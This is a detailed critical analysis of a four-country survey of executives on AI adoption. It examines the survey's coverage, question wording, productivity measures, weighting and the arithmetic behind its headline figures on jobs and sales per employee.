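These differences in coverage complicate comparisons between countries. Unlike the British figure for AI use, the German one includes firms with fewer than ten employees, which by itself should make it slightly lower. The effect is limited because the German average is weighted by employment, so a firm with three workers has very little influence on it.

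Small firms could affect the Australian results much more, because every firm there counts equally. A café with three staff has as much influence as a mining company with thousands. Macquarie reports that its respondents come from small, medium and large businesses, but not how many come from each. The Australian figures describe small business if most of the 602 firms were small, but they are closer to what the other three panels measure if Macquarie set quotas to bring in more large firms.

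## What the executives were asked, and when

The four panels recruit firms differently, but executives in all four answered nearly the same questions about AI. These covered the technologies the firm uses, the executive's personal use, AI's effect on the number of employees, and its effect on sales per employee, which is the survey's measure of productivity. Every question except the one about personal use had a second part about the next three years. Executives answered by ticking boxes.

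### AI use at the firm

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives which AI technologies their business currently uses, and let them tick any number of options from a list that included "other". 41% of firms use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to generate text, which was the most common choice. About 30% process data with machine learning (software that learns patterns from data), and a similar share create visual content with AI. Fewer use image processing (20%), robotics (9%) or autonomous vehicles (3%).

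A firm counts as using AI if its executive ticked any of the boxes. The 69% adoption figure therefore covers both a bank that has used machine learning to spot fraud for years and a builder who began writing quotes with ChatGPT last month. It could also cover a factory whose only "AI" is an ordinary welding robot. There can't be many such factories, though, because only 9% of firms use robotics and some of those must have ticked another box.

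The question sets no minimum amount of use and leaves executives to decide whether a few employees using a chatbot on their own initiative counts. Yotzov and colleagues acknowledge that adoption measures whether firms use AI, not how intensively. The number of boxes ticked is a slightly better guide to intensity. British firms ticked 1.4 on average, or about 2.2 among firms that use AI.

Executives then ticked the technologies they "intend to make use of" over the next three years. Across the four countries, 75% of firms expect to use at least one, and the most common choice is data processing with machine learning.

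The 75% may be too low, because some executives seem to have misread the question. In the three British industries that use AI most, fewer firms expect to use it in the next three years than use it now. The share falls from 87% to 84% in professional and scientific firms, from 86% to 80% in finance and insurance, and from 83% to 79% in information and communications. Some executives probably thought the question was about additional technologies and did not tick the ones they already had, since it is hard to believe that one in twenty British financial firms plans to give up AI.

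### The executive's own use

The survey asked executives how much time they personally spend using AI in a typical working week and offered four answers. Across all four countries, 28% chose "not at all", 41% up to one hour, 24% one to five hours and 7% more than five hours. The top answer does not distinguish an executive who uses AI for six hours a week from one who uses it all day.

Yotzov and colleagues consider these answers more reliable than those about the firm, because executives know their own habits best. They also treat personal use as a rough sign of adoption across the business, since a boss who sees what AI can do may tell others to use it. That link is weaker, because most respondents to the British panel are finance directors, and a finance director who never uses a chatbot may still work at a firm where many programmers do.

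### Effects on jobs and on sales per employee

For the two questions about effects, executives chose from five answers: a large positive effect (more than 5%), a small positive effect (less than 5%), no effect, a small negative effect or a large negative effect. They chose once for the past three years and once for the next three. Each answer refers to the total effect over the three years, not an annual rate.

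The question is about AI's contribution, not whether the firm grew. Suppose a firm went from 100 employees to 110, but would have hired two more people without AI. The correct answer is "small negative", even though employment rose. To answer correctly, the executive has to imagine the firm's last three years without AI, which is much harder than looking up the payroll.

The question also does not specify whose use of AI counts. The executives reported how "the adoption of artificial intelligence technologies" had affected employment in their business, which could mean adoption by that business alone or by others as well. If a translation agency that uses no AI had lost half its customers to chatbots, its director could reasonably answer "large negative", or "no effect" because the agency never adopted AI.

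The number of jobs that the 5% boundary represents depends on the size of the firm. At a company with 15 employees, one job is nearly 7% of the workforce, so the effect is "large" if AI removes even one. AI could remove 40 jobs at a company with 1,000 employees and the effect would still be "small".

Far fewer executives chose "no effect" for the future than for the past. For employment, 63% expect no effect over the next three years, 18% expect a small negative effect and 8% a large negative one. The remaining 11% or so expect AI to create jobs at their firm. For sales per employee, 60% expect no effect, 25% a small positive effect and 12% a large positive one.

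The three central-bank panels often ask for much more precise answers than these. The Decision Maker Panel's *May 2025 DMP Questions* (2025), for example, asked British executives for their quarterly sales revenue in thousands of pounds, to two significant figures. Between April and June, the Bundesbank (2026) asked half of its respondents for up to five possible changes in their sales over the coming year, from lowest to highest, and then for the probability of each. American executives are used to similar questions about probabilities.

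Five boxes are quicker to fill in and easier to compare across countries, but they give executives no way to express uncertainty. An executive might see a 90% chance that AI will not affect employment and a 10% chance that it will cut employment by 30%. That executive expects a 3% cut on average, but many people in that position would tick "no effect" because it is by far the most likely outcome. If many executives think AI will probably have little effect on employment but could cut it sharply, the survey understates the job losses they expect on average.

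### Whether firms without AI answered too

The meaning of "nine in ten firms report no effect" depends on whether all firms answered or only those with AI. Yotzov and colleagues do not explain which firms were asked about effects, but their British results make it fairly clear that the figures include firms without AI.

The researchers ran one analysis of which British firms use AI and two of the effects that firms expect from it. Each analysis covers 2,793 firms, of which only 63.6% use AI. If only users had been asked about effects, the last two analyses would cover about 1,780 firms. Either non-users also answered those questions or the researchers entered "no effect" for them.

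It makes sense to include firms without AI in the forecasts, because they may adopt it next year. But including them in the figures for the past makes AI's effect look smaller than it has been among firms that use it. Across the four countries, 31% of firms don't use AI and 11% report an effect on productivity. If every non-user reported no effect, the 11% all come from the 69% that use AI, so about 16% of users have seen an effect. Most firms with AI have still noticed no change in sales per employee.

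This calculation assumes that the other three panels treated non-users the same way as the British one. The Bundesbank's January questionnaire would show whether the German panel did, because the bank prints any restriction on who sees a question directly above that question.

### How similar the questions were

Yotzov and colleagues describe the match between the questionnaires in several ways. In the conclusion of the March text, they write that all four surveys used "identical questions", but in their account of the German panel, they write that its questions "follow analogous SBU and DMP questions". In the February text, they likewise wrote that all four teams used the same questions but that the German ones were "based on" the American and British ones. The NBER used "identical" in its May summary. In slides for a central banking conference in June, Yotzov and colleagues used "a consistent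 set of questions", which is probably the best description.

The notes under the charts give one English wording for all four countries, but the Bundesbank publishes its questionnaires in German as well as English, so at least one of the four versions depends on a translation. Most of the items are easy to translate. The hardest is "volume of sales per employee", because German has separate words for the quantity a firm sells (*Absatz*) and the money it takes in (*Umsatz*). A firm that raises its prices can increase its *Umsatz* without selling more.

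The option to say "don't know" may matter more than the translation. The Bundesbank's April to June questionnaire offered "don't know" and "no answer" on many questions, but only when a respondent tried to continue without choosing an answer. If it did the same in January, German executives who didn't know how AI had affected their sales could avoid guessing. Without that option, executives who don't know would naturally choose "no effect". The published charts divide the responses among only the five substantive answers, so the authors must have dropped any "don't know" responses before calculating percentages.

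### The calendar

Only the British panel collected answers in all three months of the fieldwork. The firm counts below are the rounded ones from the June slides.

| Country | Panel | When executives answered | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | SBU | November 2025 | 1,100 |
| United Kingdom | DMP | November 2025 to January 2026 | 2,000 |
| Australia | BOSS | December 1–8, 2025 | 600 |
| Germany | BOP-F | January 2026, for about three weeks | 2,700 |

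These numbers add up to 6,400, but Yotzov and colleagues describe the total as "around 6000" in the same slides. The difference may come from executives who took part but skipped some of the AI questions. That would also explain why the paper gives about 2,500 responses for Germany while the slides give 2,700 firms.

German executives answered about two months after American executives, which slightly distorts the comparison between the two countries. British adoption rose by 10 percentage points between the spring of 2025 and the following winter, or roughly one point a month. If German adoption was rising at the same pace, it would have been about 63% in November, compared with the 65% recorded in January. American adoption was 78%, so the American lead would then be 15 points rather than 13.

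### The British wave of early 2025

The Bank of England first asked its panel the AI questions between February and April 2025, nine months before the main study. No other country has an earlier wave, so the British answers are the only evidence of how adoption and expectations changed over time.

| British panel | Early 2025 | November 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 61% | 71% |
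| Executives who never use AI at work | 45% | 25% |
| Executives' average weekly use | 0.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Expected effect on employment, next three years | −0.8% | −1.4% |
| Expected effect on sales per employee, next three years | +1.5% | +1.9% |

The early 2025 figures for executives' own use cover only February and March. Because the panel rotates its topics over three months, the question about personal use may have reached only two thirds of the members in that wave.

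The two waves also contain somewhat different firms. Yotzov and colleagues have answers from 2,793 British firms, but only about 2,000 of those answered in the winter, so roughly 800 answered only in the spring. The changing mix of firms could explain part of the increase in adoption, but is unlikely to explain most of it, because the Bank recruited and weighted the firms in the same way both times. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about three points between two random samples of 2,000 firms.

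Every technology on the list became more common. Text generation rose only from 29% to 33%, so chatbots do not appear to be the main reason for the increase. Visual content creation rose from 19% to 29%, and "other" rose the most, from 23% to 35%. More than a third of British firms therefore use AI that their executives could not match to any of the six named technologies. This may include tools that combine several functions, such as AI assistants in office software, or uses that the list omits, such as writing code.

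Between the two waves, British executives' forecasts of productivity gains and job cuts grew, but their implied forecast for output did not. They came to expect AI to help them employ fewer people more than to help them sell more. Yotzov and colleagues calculate the effect on output by adding the effects on productivity and employment, which gives about 0.7% for the spring and 0.5% for the winter.

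### Fewer hires or more departures

In January 2026 the Bank of England added a question about how firms would reduce employment. Executives who expected AI to lower their number of employees rated how important it would be to hire fewer people and to have more existing employees leave. About two thirds of the expected reduction comes from lower hiring.

The result is plausible, since not replacing people who leave is cheaper and less painful than dismissing them, but it rests on very few firms. The Bank put the question to half of the firms it surveyed that month, about 330 firms or a sixth of the British sample, and only those that expected job cuts answered. Across the four countries, 26% of firms expect AI to reduce employment. If the British share is similar, around 90 executives answered, so the true share could easily be half or four fifths. The remaining third covers employees who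 resign or retire as well as those who are laid off.

### What employees expected

Executives decide how many people to hire, but their employees may see AI's effects on daily work more clearly. To compare the two groups, Yotzov and colleagues added questions to the December 2025 SWAA, a monthly survey of American residents aged 20 to 64. About 3,000 people answered. They kept only respondents who had worked for pay in the previous week and passed attention checks, and weighted the answers to match the American population by age, sex, education and earnings.

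| Average effect of AI | US employees | US executives |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, past three years | +0.33% | −0.09% |
| Employment, next three years | +0.45% | −1.19% |
| Sales per employee, past three years | +0.49% | +0.24% |
| Sales per employee, next three years | +0.92% | +2.25% |

Employees expect AI to add jobs at their firm, while executives expect it to remove them. In their abstract, Yotzov and colleagues compare the employees' forecast with the average forecast of executives in all four countries, a 0.7% cut. The employees were all American, so American executives are the better comparison. Using only their forecast widens the gap from about 1.1 percentage points to 1.6.

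Part of the gap may come from who the employees work for. The SBU leaves out government, but the paper mentions excluding only contractors and the self-employed from the employee results. If teachers and civil servants took part, they were describing employers that the SBU does not cover, and many of them had to estimate "sales per worker" for an organisation that has no sales.

Yotzov and colleagues call the employees' questions "identical" to the executives', but employees were asked about "sales per worker (productivity)", while the executives' question doesn't mention productivity. Someone who sees that word may think about how much work gets done instead of sales. The employment questions are much closer in wording, so wording is unlikely to explain why employees and executives disagree about jobs.

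The questions about personal use differ more. Employees reported how much time they had spent actively using generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content, on the days they used it in the previous week. Executives chose a band for their use of any AI in a typical week. Employees averaged 1.8 hours and American executives 1.7, but the similarity means little because employees were recalling a particular week and executives were estimating their usual use. A separate survey of about 2,000 British employees in December 2025 found an average of about two hours, compared with 1.4 for British executives. Yotzov and colleagues describe the question for British employees as identical to the one for American employees.

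In the paper's summary table, the American employees' averages for sales per employee, 0.49% for the past and 0.92% for the future, are identical to the Australian executives' averages. The two groups' averages for past employment differ by only 0.01 points. This could be chance, or someone may have copied figures into the wrong column. The employment forecasts, on which the headline comparison depends, clearly differ between the two groups.

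### Later waves and revisions

Yotzov and colleagues wrote in March that they would repeat the surveys twice a year from 2026. In their June slides, they gave May to July 2026 as the next window and planned to add Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea. They still presented the winter results, but raised the figure for the median size of firms in the panels from about 100 employees to about 250 without explaining why.

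Germany could have taken part only in July, the last month of that window, because the Bundesbank used the same questionnaire from April to June and it had no questions about AI. The group that answered in January was due to be surveyed again in July, so if the AI questions returned that month, the Bundesbank could compare many of the same firms' answers six months apart.

At the end of August, the NBER was still distributing the March revision by Yotzov and colleagues, with its original thirteen authors. The paper's NBER page has since added Chanya Chawla, Samil Oh, Katia Garcia Loredo and Monique Reid as authors. They may belong to the teams in the new countries.

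Adding countries would make the "all firms" averages harder to compare over time. The pooled adoption rate could fall just because a country with low adoption joined the survey, even if adoption rose in all four original countries. Comparing results within each country avoids this problem.

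## How productivity was measured

In *Firm Data on AI*, executives estimated how much AI had changed productivity at their own firms. Yotzov and colleagues define productivity as the volume of sales per employee, but nobody calculated this figure before and after a firm adopted AI. The estimates for the past three years average to a gain of 0.29%, and 89% of them were "no effect".

The panels hold some of the data for a before-and-after calculation. The Decision Maker Panel regularly asks British firms for their sales revenue in pounds and their number of employees, both now and a year earlier. Dividing sales by employees shows how productivity changed, but not how much of the change came from AI. Sales per employee can also rise because a competitor closed or the firm sold a branch that needed a lot of staff. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would have to compare firms that adopted it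 with similar firms that did not. Yotzov and colleagues instead relied on executives to judge that effect.

### Volume and revenue

Volume is the quantity a firm sells, while revenue also depends on its prices. If a bakery raises the price of a loaf from £3 to £3.30 and sells the same number of loaves, its revenue rises by 10% but its volume doesn't change. Economists prefer to measure productivity by volume because a higher price doesn't mean the bakers make more bread.

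Ordinary inflation shouldn't affect the answers, because the question is about AI's effect and most prices would have risen without AI. The distinction between volume and revenue matters when AI changes a firm's prices. Suppose a firm that transcribes recordings uses AI to cut its prices by 20%, and the same staff then transcribe 25% more hours of audio. Volume per employee has risen by 25%, but revenue per employee hasn't changed, because 0.8 times 1.25 is 1. An executive thinking of volume should tick "large positive", while one thinking of revenue would tick "no effect".

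The Decision Maker Panel's May 2025 questionnaire asked British executives for their firm's "SALES REVENUE" in one question, the average price it charges in another, and the effect of American tariffs on its "SALES volume" in a third. The notes to the tariff question list the tariff rates and tell firms to leave out their overseas operations, but they don't explain what "volume" means.

Many executives probably took "volume of sales" to mean turnover. A bank or a law firm has no obvious unit to count, as a bakery has loaves, so its finance director is likely to think of income. Volume and turnover are hardest to tell apart in finance and professional services, which are also the British industries that use AI most. The confusion probably had little effect on the results for the past three years, since few firms can have changed their prices much because of AI. It could matter more for the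 forecasts if competition forces firms to pass savings from AI on to customers.

In the Decision Maker Panel, organisations funded mainly by grants or donations are told to report those in place of sales revenue. If a charity uses AI to help more people with the same donations and staff, it becomes more productive, but its "sales" per employee don't change.

### Value added per hour and total factor productivity

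Official statistics usually measure labour productivity as value added per hour worked. Value added is a firm's sales minus the goods and services it buys from other firms, so it measures what the firm itself contributes. Sales per employee uses total sales instead of value added, and the number of employees instead of hours worked.

The survey measures productivity as sales per employee, which does not account for changes in hours worked. If AI allowed a firm's staff to work four days a week instead of five and still sell as much, value added per hour would rise by 25%, but sales per employee would not change.

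Sales per employee can overstate productivity gains when a firm buys in work its own staff used to do. For example, a firm with 100 employees, sales of £10 million and purchases of £4 million has value added of £6 million, or £60,000 per employee. If it closes its five-person help desk and pays an AI company £300,000 a year to answer customers instead, sales per employee rise from £100,000 to about £105,300, enough to count as "large positive". Value added falls to £5.7 million, but with 95 employees that is still £60,000 each.

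Sales per employee also ignores what the AI costs. National accounts generally treat software subscriptions as purchases from another firm, which reduce value added but not sales. *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of American finance executives. The median firm with fewer than 500 employees expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median larger firm $258. The median firm in the sample had 118 employees and the median revenue was $46 million, which suggests sales of roughly $390,000 per employee and AI spending of about 0.1% of sales. That is small so far, but so is AI's whole effect over three years, which American executives in the four-country survey put at 0.24%.

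Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Economists often write output as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, α is capital's share of income (often about 0.3) and A is TFP. If a factory doubles its output per worker by installing a great many robots, some of the gain comes from the extra capital and only the rest counts as TFP. Sales per employee combines the two. For ordinary firms using AI, this may not matter much yet. Baslandze and colleagues attribute only about 15% of the gains implied by their survey to extra capital per worker, because most firms rent AI through subscriptions instead of buying equipment.

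The choice of measure matters when comparing the executives' forecasts with those of economists. Yotzov and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American TFP by at most 0.66% over ten years, and contrast it with a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity. If capital grows in line with output, as standard models assume in the long run, Acemoglu's TFP gain of 0.66% raises labour productivity by 0.66/0.7, or about 0.9%, which is still less than 0.1% a year. American executives expect a gain of 2.25% over three years, or about 0.75% a year, which is eight times Acemoglu's upper limit and half of the Goldman Sachs figure. The different definitions of productivity explain only a small part of the gaps between the three forecasts.

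### When AI saves time but sales per employee stay the same

In the same firm of 100 people, before it closes its help desk, AI saves 20 employees 5% of their working time each. The total equals one full-time employee's working time, or 1% of the firm's labour. Whether sales per employee rise depends on what the firm does with that time.

| Use of the saved time | Sales volume per employee | Value added per hour | Correct answer |
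|---|---|---|---|
| Staff make and sell 1% more | +1% | +1% | Small positive |
| One person leaves and the firm doesn't hire a replacement | +1% | +1% | Small positive |
| Staff go home earlier on the same pay | 0 | +1% | No effect |
| Staff take over £50,000 of work from an outside supplier | 0 | +0.8% | No effect |
| Staff do the same work more carefully, at the same price | 0 | 0, unless statisticians adjust for quality | No effect |
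| Staff spend longer in meetings | 0 | 0 | No effect |

AI has saved the same amount of time in every row, but "no effect" is the correct answer in four of them. An executive who chooses "no effect" may therefore know that staff finish some tasks faster.

The two uses that raise sales per employee are also hard to achieve. To sell 1% more, the firm needs customers who want to buy 1% more, and the people with spare time have to be the ones whose work limits its output. If the 20 work in accounts, closing the books sooner won't bring in orders. Cutting a job is hard too, because the saved time is divided among 20 people. Each gains only two hours in a 40-hour week, so the firm has to rearrange their duties before it can manage with 99 people.

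An executive's answer may reflect better quality if they think of revenue. If customers will pay 1% more for more careful work, revenue per employee rises by 1% while the volume of sales stays the same. The survey asks about volume, so the correct answer would strictly be "no effect". In this case, the usual mistake of answering about revenue instead would bring the answer closer to what economists want to know.

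### Perceived and implied gains in the CFO survey

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, the other Atlanta Fed paper on executives and AI, provides evidence that wording matters. Baslandze and colleagues asked the same people about productivity in two ways. The May revision covers 734 executives, slightly fewer than the March version. By June, a summary by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, *AI, productivity, and work*, listed the paper as forthcoming in the *Journal of Finance: Insights and Perspectives*.

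Most responses came from the CFO Survey, a quarterly panel run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. Between November 11 and December 8, 2025, 602 of its roughly 2,500 members responded, a rate of 24%. Among members who had answered at least once in 2024 or 2025, the rate was 45%. Another 132 responses came from finance executives the researchers reached through a professional association, the Nasdaq stock exchange and Duke's alumni network.

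Each executive reported how the firm's use of AI had affected several outcomes over the past 12 months, and how they expected it to affect those outcomes over the next 12. These included "Labor Productivity (output per worker)", revenue and total employment. Executives at firms that had spent nothing on AI also answered, since their staff might use free tools.

Baslandze and colleagues call executives' direct answers about output per worker "reported" or "perceived" productivity. They calculate "implied" productivity by subtracting AI's effect on employment from its effect on revenue. If AI raised a firm's revenue by 3% and its employment by 1%, the implied gain in revenue per worker is about 2%.

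| Average effect of AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported: output per worker | +1.8% | +3.0% |
| Implied: revenue per worker | +0.6% | +1.8% |

The reported gain for 2025 is three times the implied gain. Reported gains also exceed implied gains in all four broad sectors the researchers compared. They assigned each answer a percentage from the middle of its range, and the gap remained when they used the lower and upper ends instead. Weighting the firms to match the American economy changes each of the four averages by at most 0.1 points.

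The puzzle is clearest among firms with fewer than 500 employees. On average, their executives reported that in 2025 AI raised output per worker by 1.67%, raised revenue by 0.54% and left employment almost unchanged. With almost the same number of workers, total output should also have risen by about 1.67%, but revenue rose only about a third as much.

In the March abstract, Baslandze and colleagues contrasted "perceived" gains with "measured" ones. "Measured" is misleading, because the implied gains are also perceptions. They come from the same executives' estimates of what AI did to revenue and employment, not from company accounts. The revised text describes the implied gains for 2026 (1.62% at small firms and 2.41% at large ones) as medians, but they must be averages. Weighted by the number of firms in each group, they give the overall average of 1.8%, while the median for the whole sample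 is zero.

### Why the two figures differ

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap mostly reflects delay, along with quality improvements that don't yet show in revenue. John Graham, the Duke professor who directs the CFO Survey, described the delay in the Richmond Fed's *What CFOs Say About AI Adoption* (2026). A firm might spend the first half of 2026 training its staff to use AI, produce more in the second half and not sell the extra output until 2027. He compared the gap with the "productivity paradox" of the economist Robert Solow, who said in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

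Executives reported a 1.8% gain in output per worker for 2025, and their forecasts imply the same gain in revenue per worker for 2026. The two figures are also close within each sector. This fits a delay of about a year between gains in output and gains in revenue. But the 2026 figure was only a forecast, and executives who are generally hopeful about AI would produce the same pattern. If the delay is real, the same firms should report much larger effects on revenue when they look back on 2026.

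Another possible explanation is that executives exaggerated the productivity gains. Many firms don't record output per worker, so an executive who has just paid for AI can easily believe that productivity rose. Finance executives see revenue figures every month, so they are less likely to misjudge revenue in the same way.

The March version also contains direct evidence that some useful effects of AI don't reach sales. Baslandze and colleagues compared firms' reasons for investing in AI with their gains. Among firms that had invested, those that considered production efficiency very important reported gains in output per worker that were 1.1 percentage points higher in 2025, but their implied gains in revenue per worker were no higher. Firms that wanted to reach or serve customers better had implied gains that were 0.8 points higher, but their reported gains were no higher. These are correlations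 among fewer than 400 firms, but they make sense, because AI that brings in customers raises sales at once, while AI that speeds up internal work raises sales only if the firm finds a use for the time saved.

Quality is harder to compare because executives didn't rate AI's effect on the quality of products or output until a later wave, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Codebook*. In the revised paper, the average effect on quality for 2025 is 0.74% at large firms and 0.46% at small ones. Both are well below the reported gains in output per worker, so quality alone probably can't explain the gap.

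The contrast matters for the claim that nine in ten firms have seen no effect on productivity. In the four-country survey, 91% of American executives reported no effect on sales per employee over three years. In the CFO survey, at least a quarter reported that output per worker had risen in a single year, but no more than about a quarter gave answers that imply a rise in revenue per worker. The two surveys also differ in their firms and answer options, so wording can't explain the whole difference. Still, more executives in the four-country survey would probably have reported gains from AI if they had been asked about output per worker.

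### Other productivity figures in *Firm Data on AI*

Yotzov and colleagues also use "productivity" for three measures unrelated to executives' estimates of AI's effect. They use these measures to find out which kinds of firms adopt AI.

| Measure | Firms | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Real value added per employee | British | Latest company accounts |
| Sales revenue per employee, adjusted for inflation | American | SBU answers |
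| Real sales growth minus employment growth | British | DMP answers |

The American measure, sales per employee, can rank firms quite differently from the British measure of value added based on company accounts. A wholesaler that buys goods for £95 and sells them for £100 has high sales per employee but little value added, because most of each sale goes to its suppliers.

In both countries, more productive firms are more likely to use AI. In Britain, a firm with twice the value added per employee of another is about 4 percentage points more likely to use it. When Yotzov and colleagues account for other characteristics, such as size and wages, the difference roughly halves and could plausibly be due to chance.

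The growth measure comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. British firms whose productivity grew 10 percentage points faster in 2025 were about 2 points more likely to use AI. This doesn't show that AI caused the growth, because successful firms may have more money to try new technology, or better managers who raise productivity and adopt AI early.

The abstract refers to productivity in two senses. It describes "higher usage rates at younger and more productive firms" and, two sentences later, reports that nine in ten executives saw no impact on productivity. These findings are compatible because firms that were already productive may adopt AI more often without AI having made them more productive so far.

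Yotzov and colleagues derive output from sales per employee, so the predicted 0.8% rise in output is strictly a rise in the volume of sales. It matches a rise in value added, and therefore in gross domestic product, only if firms' purchases from other firms stay the same share of their sales. If firms replace staff with services from AI companies, sales will overstate what the firms themselves produce.

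### The case for sales per employee

Despite these limits, sales per employee is a sensible measure for a five-minute survey. A chief executive or finance director knows the firm's sales and headcount. Few could give its value added per hour without looking up purchases and hours worked, and hardly any could estimate its TFP. With a harder question, more respondents would probably have guessed or left the answer blank.

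The question also works in every country and almost every industry. A percentage change needs no currency conversion, and the answers don't depend on national accounting rules. Researchers can derive an effect on output from the answers, which they couldn't do with a vaguer question about efficiency.

Baslandze and colleagues stress another advantage of asking executives directly for AI's effect, which is that executives can at least try to separate it from everything else that happened to the firm, such as a rise in interest rates or the loss of a big customer.

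The measure suits the central banks that ran three of the four panels. They need to know whether AI is changing firms' sales and employment, because both affect inflation and unemployment. Saving two hours a week in an accounts department doesn't change either figure until the firm sells more or hires fewer people.

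## How ticked boxes became percentages

Executives answered by ticking boxes such as "small positive effect". Yotzov and colleagues gave each box a number, averaged the numbers within each country, and then averaged the four countries, weighting each by the number of executives who answered there. The estimate that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% was calculated this way. Outsiders can redo most of this arithmetic from the published results. The averaging across countries affects the headline figures most. Weighting countries by workforce instead would raise the estimate of 1.75 million fewer jobs to about 2.4 million.

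### The number behind each box

| Effect on employment or sales per employee | Counts as | Executive's own AI use per week | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large positive (more than 5%) | +7.5% | More than 5 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Small positive (less than 5%) | +2.5% | 1 to 5 hours | 3 hours |
| No effect | 0 | Up to 1 hour | 0.5 hours |
| Small negative (less than 5%) | −2.5% | Not at all | 0 |
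| Large negative (more than 5%) | −7.5% | | |

The researchers gave each box with a lower and upper limit the value of its midpoint, so an effect between 0 and 5% counts as 2.5%, and one to five hours counts as three. "More than 5%" has no upper limit and therefore no midpoint, so they had to pick a value. They chose 7.5%, which is halfway between 5 and 10%, but don't explain why.

These values reproduce the published productivity forecast. Besides the 25% of firms that expect a small gain in sales per employee, the 12% that expect a large one and the 60% that expect no effect, about 3% must expect a loss. If all of those expect a small loss, the average is

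0.25 × 2.5 + 0.12 × 7.5 − 0.03 × 2.5 = 1.45%

The published average is 1.44%. It would be 1.30% if the 3% had all ticked "large negative", so nearly all of them must have expected a small loss.

The same method can estimate how many firms expect small and large job gains, a split that Yotzov and colleagues leave out of their text. The 18% of firms that expect small job cuts (counted as −2.5%) and the 8% that expect large ones (counted as −7.5%) together contribute −1.05 points to the average employment forecast. The published average is −0.68%, so the 11% or so of firms that expect AI to add jobs must contribute about +0.37 points. That works out at roughly 9% of firms expecting a small increase and 2% a large one.

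For executives' own use of AI, the sum is 0.41 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 3 + 0.07 × 7.5, or 1.45 hours a week, rounded to 1.5 in the paper. The 7% of executives who ticked the top box account for more than a third of the total.

### Testing the top box

The choice of 7.5 greatly affects the forecasts. The table shows them recalculated with other values for "more than 5%", with the same value used for large gains and large losses.

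| Value given to "more than 5%" | Sales per employee | Employment | Implied output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the lowest possible) | +1.15% | −0.53% | +0.62% |
| 7.5% (the authors' choice) | +1.45% | −0.68% | +0.77% |
| 10% | +1.75% | −0.83% | +0.92% |
| 20% | +2.95% | −1.43% | +1.52% |

An average of 20% among the firms in the top box seems unlikely, at least for large companies, which dominate the weighted results. One rough check is to assume that each extra percentage point of gain is less common than the one before by a constant factor. If 12% of firms expect gains above 5% and 25% expect smaller gains, the large gains would average about 9.4% and the small ones about 2%, giving an overall forecast of around 1.6%. The paper's value for large gains would then be too low and its value for small gains too high, and the two errors would mostly cancel.

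The method counts any expected change of more than 5% as 7.5%, so it understates the largest changes. A company that plans to replace 40% of its staff with AI counts the same as one that plans to replace 6%. If firms with 1% of employment expected cuts of 40%, counting those cuts in full would take the employment forecast from −0.68% to about −1.0%. Even if every executive in all four countries expected to dismiss half their workforce, the published figure would be −7.5%. The survey can therefore show whether more firms expect effects above 5%, but not whether those effects are getting larger.

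The value assigned to the top box hardly affects the results for the past three years, since few firms ticked it. Counting "no effect" as zero matters more, because an executive whose firm gained 0.2% from AI would probably not notice and would reasonably tick "no effect". If the 89% of firms that reported no effect on productivity had gained 0.2% on average, the overall gain would be 0.47% instead of the published 0.29%.

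The published percentages imply that British chief executives personally use AI for about 2.1 hours a week and British finance directors for about 1.2. Equal shares of both groups never use it. Nearly all the difference arises because 15% of chief executives ticked the top box, for more than five hours a week, compared with 3% of finance directors. If these heavy users average 15 hours a week, the gap is about two hours rather than one.

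Yotzov and colleagues report 90% confidence intervals around the average effects. Such intervals normally account for the chance that a different sample of firms would have answered differently, but they don't account for the choice of 7.5.

### Weighting firms within a country

In the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, Yotzov and colleagues weight each answer by employment before averaging. Suppose AI removes 200 jobs at a firm with 10,000 employees and one job at a firm with ten. The firms have cut 2% and 10% of their staff, so a simple average gives 6%. Weighting by employment gives about 2%, which is the share of jobs the two firms actually lost between them (201 out of 10,010).

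Employment weights are slightly less suitable for the question about sales per employee. Economists would normally weight firms' gains by sales to find the effect on sales per employee across a whole economy. The survey gives less weight than that calculation would to a firm with few staff and large sales, such as a fuel wholesaler.

The researchers also weight executives' answers about their own AI use by the number of people their firms employ. The reported 28% of executives who never use AI at work is therefore, in three of the four countries, the share of the workforce employed by those executives' firms. The head of a company with 5,000 staff counts 100 times as much as the head of a company with 50. This weighting makes sense if personal use is treated as a sign of how far AI has spread through businesses, as the researchers do, but it is less suited to describing executives themselves.

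The British regressions give a rough idea of how much employment weights change the results, because they appear to count each of their 2,793 firms equally. Roughly 800 of those firms answered only in the spring of 2025, so the fair comparison is with a blend of the weighted winter and spring results.

| British firms | Employment-weighted (blend of both waves) | Average in the regressions |
|---|---|---|
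| Use AI | 68% | 63.6% |
| Expected effect on sales per employee | +1.8% | +1.7% |
| Expected effect on employment | −1.2% | −0.9% |

Weighting makes the expected job cuts about a third deeper but hardly changes the productivity forecast, because expected job cuts vary more with firm size than expected productivity gains do. In the regressions, a British firm with ten times as many employees as another expects an employment cut about 0.4 percentage points deeper, but a productivity gain only about 0.1 points larger.

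The Australian results are unweighted. If firm size makes as much difference to Australian executives' answers as to British ones, employment weights would change the Australian forecast from a 0.05% rise in jobs to a cut of about 0.2% or 0.3%. Australia would no longer be the only country where executives expect AI to add jobs. The paper gives no reason for leaving the Australian answers unweighted.

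### Averaging the four countries

The pooled average weights each country by its number of responses. With the rounded firm counts from the June slides by Yotzov and colleagues, but the paper's own figure for Germany, the productivity forecast is

(1,100 × 2.25 + 2,000 × 1.86 + 2,500 × 0.87 + 600 × 0.92) / 6,200 = 1.44%

which matches the published number. The same counts give −0.67% for employment, within a hundredth of a point of the published figure. They must therefore be very close to the ones the authors used.

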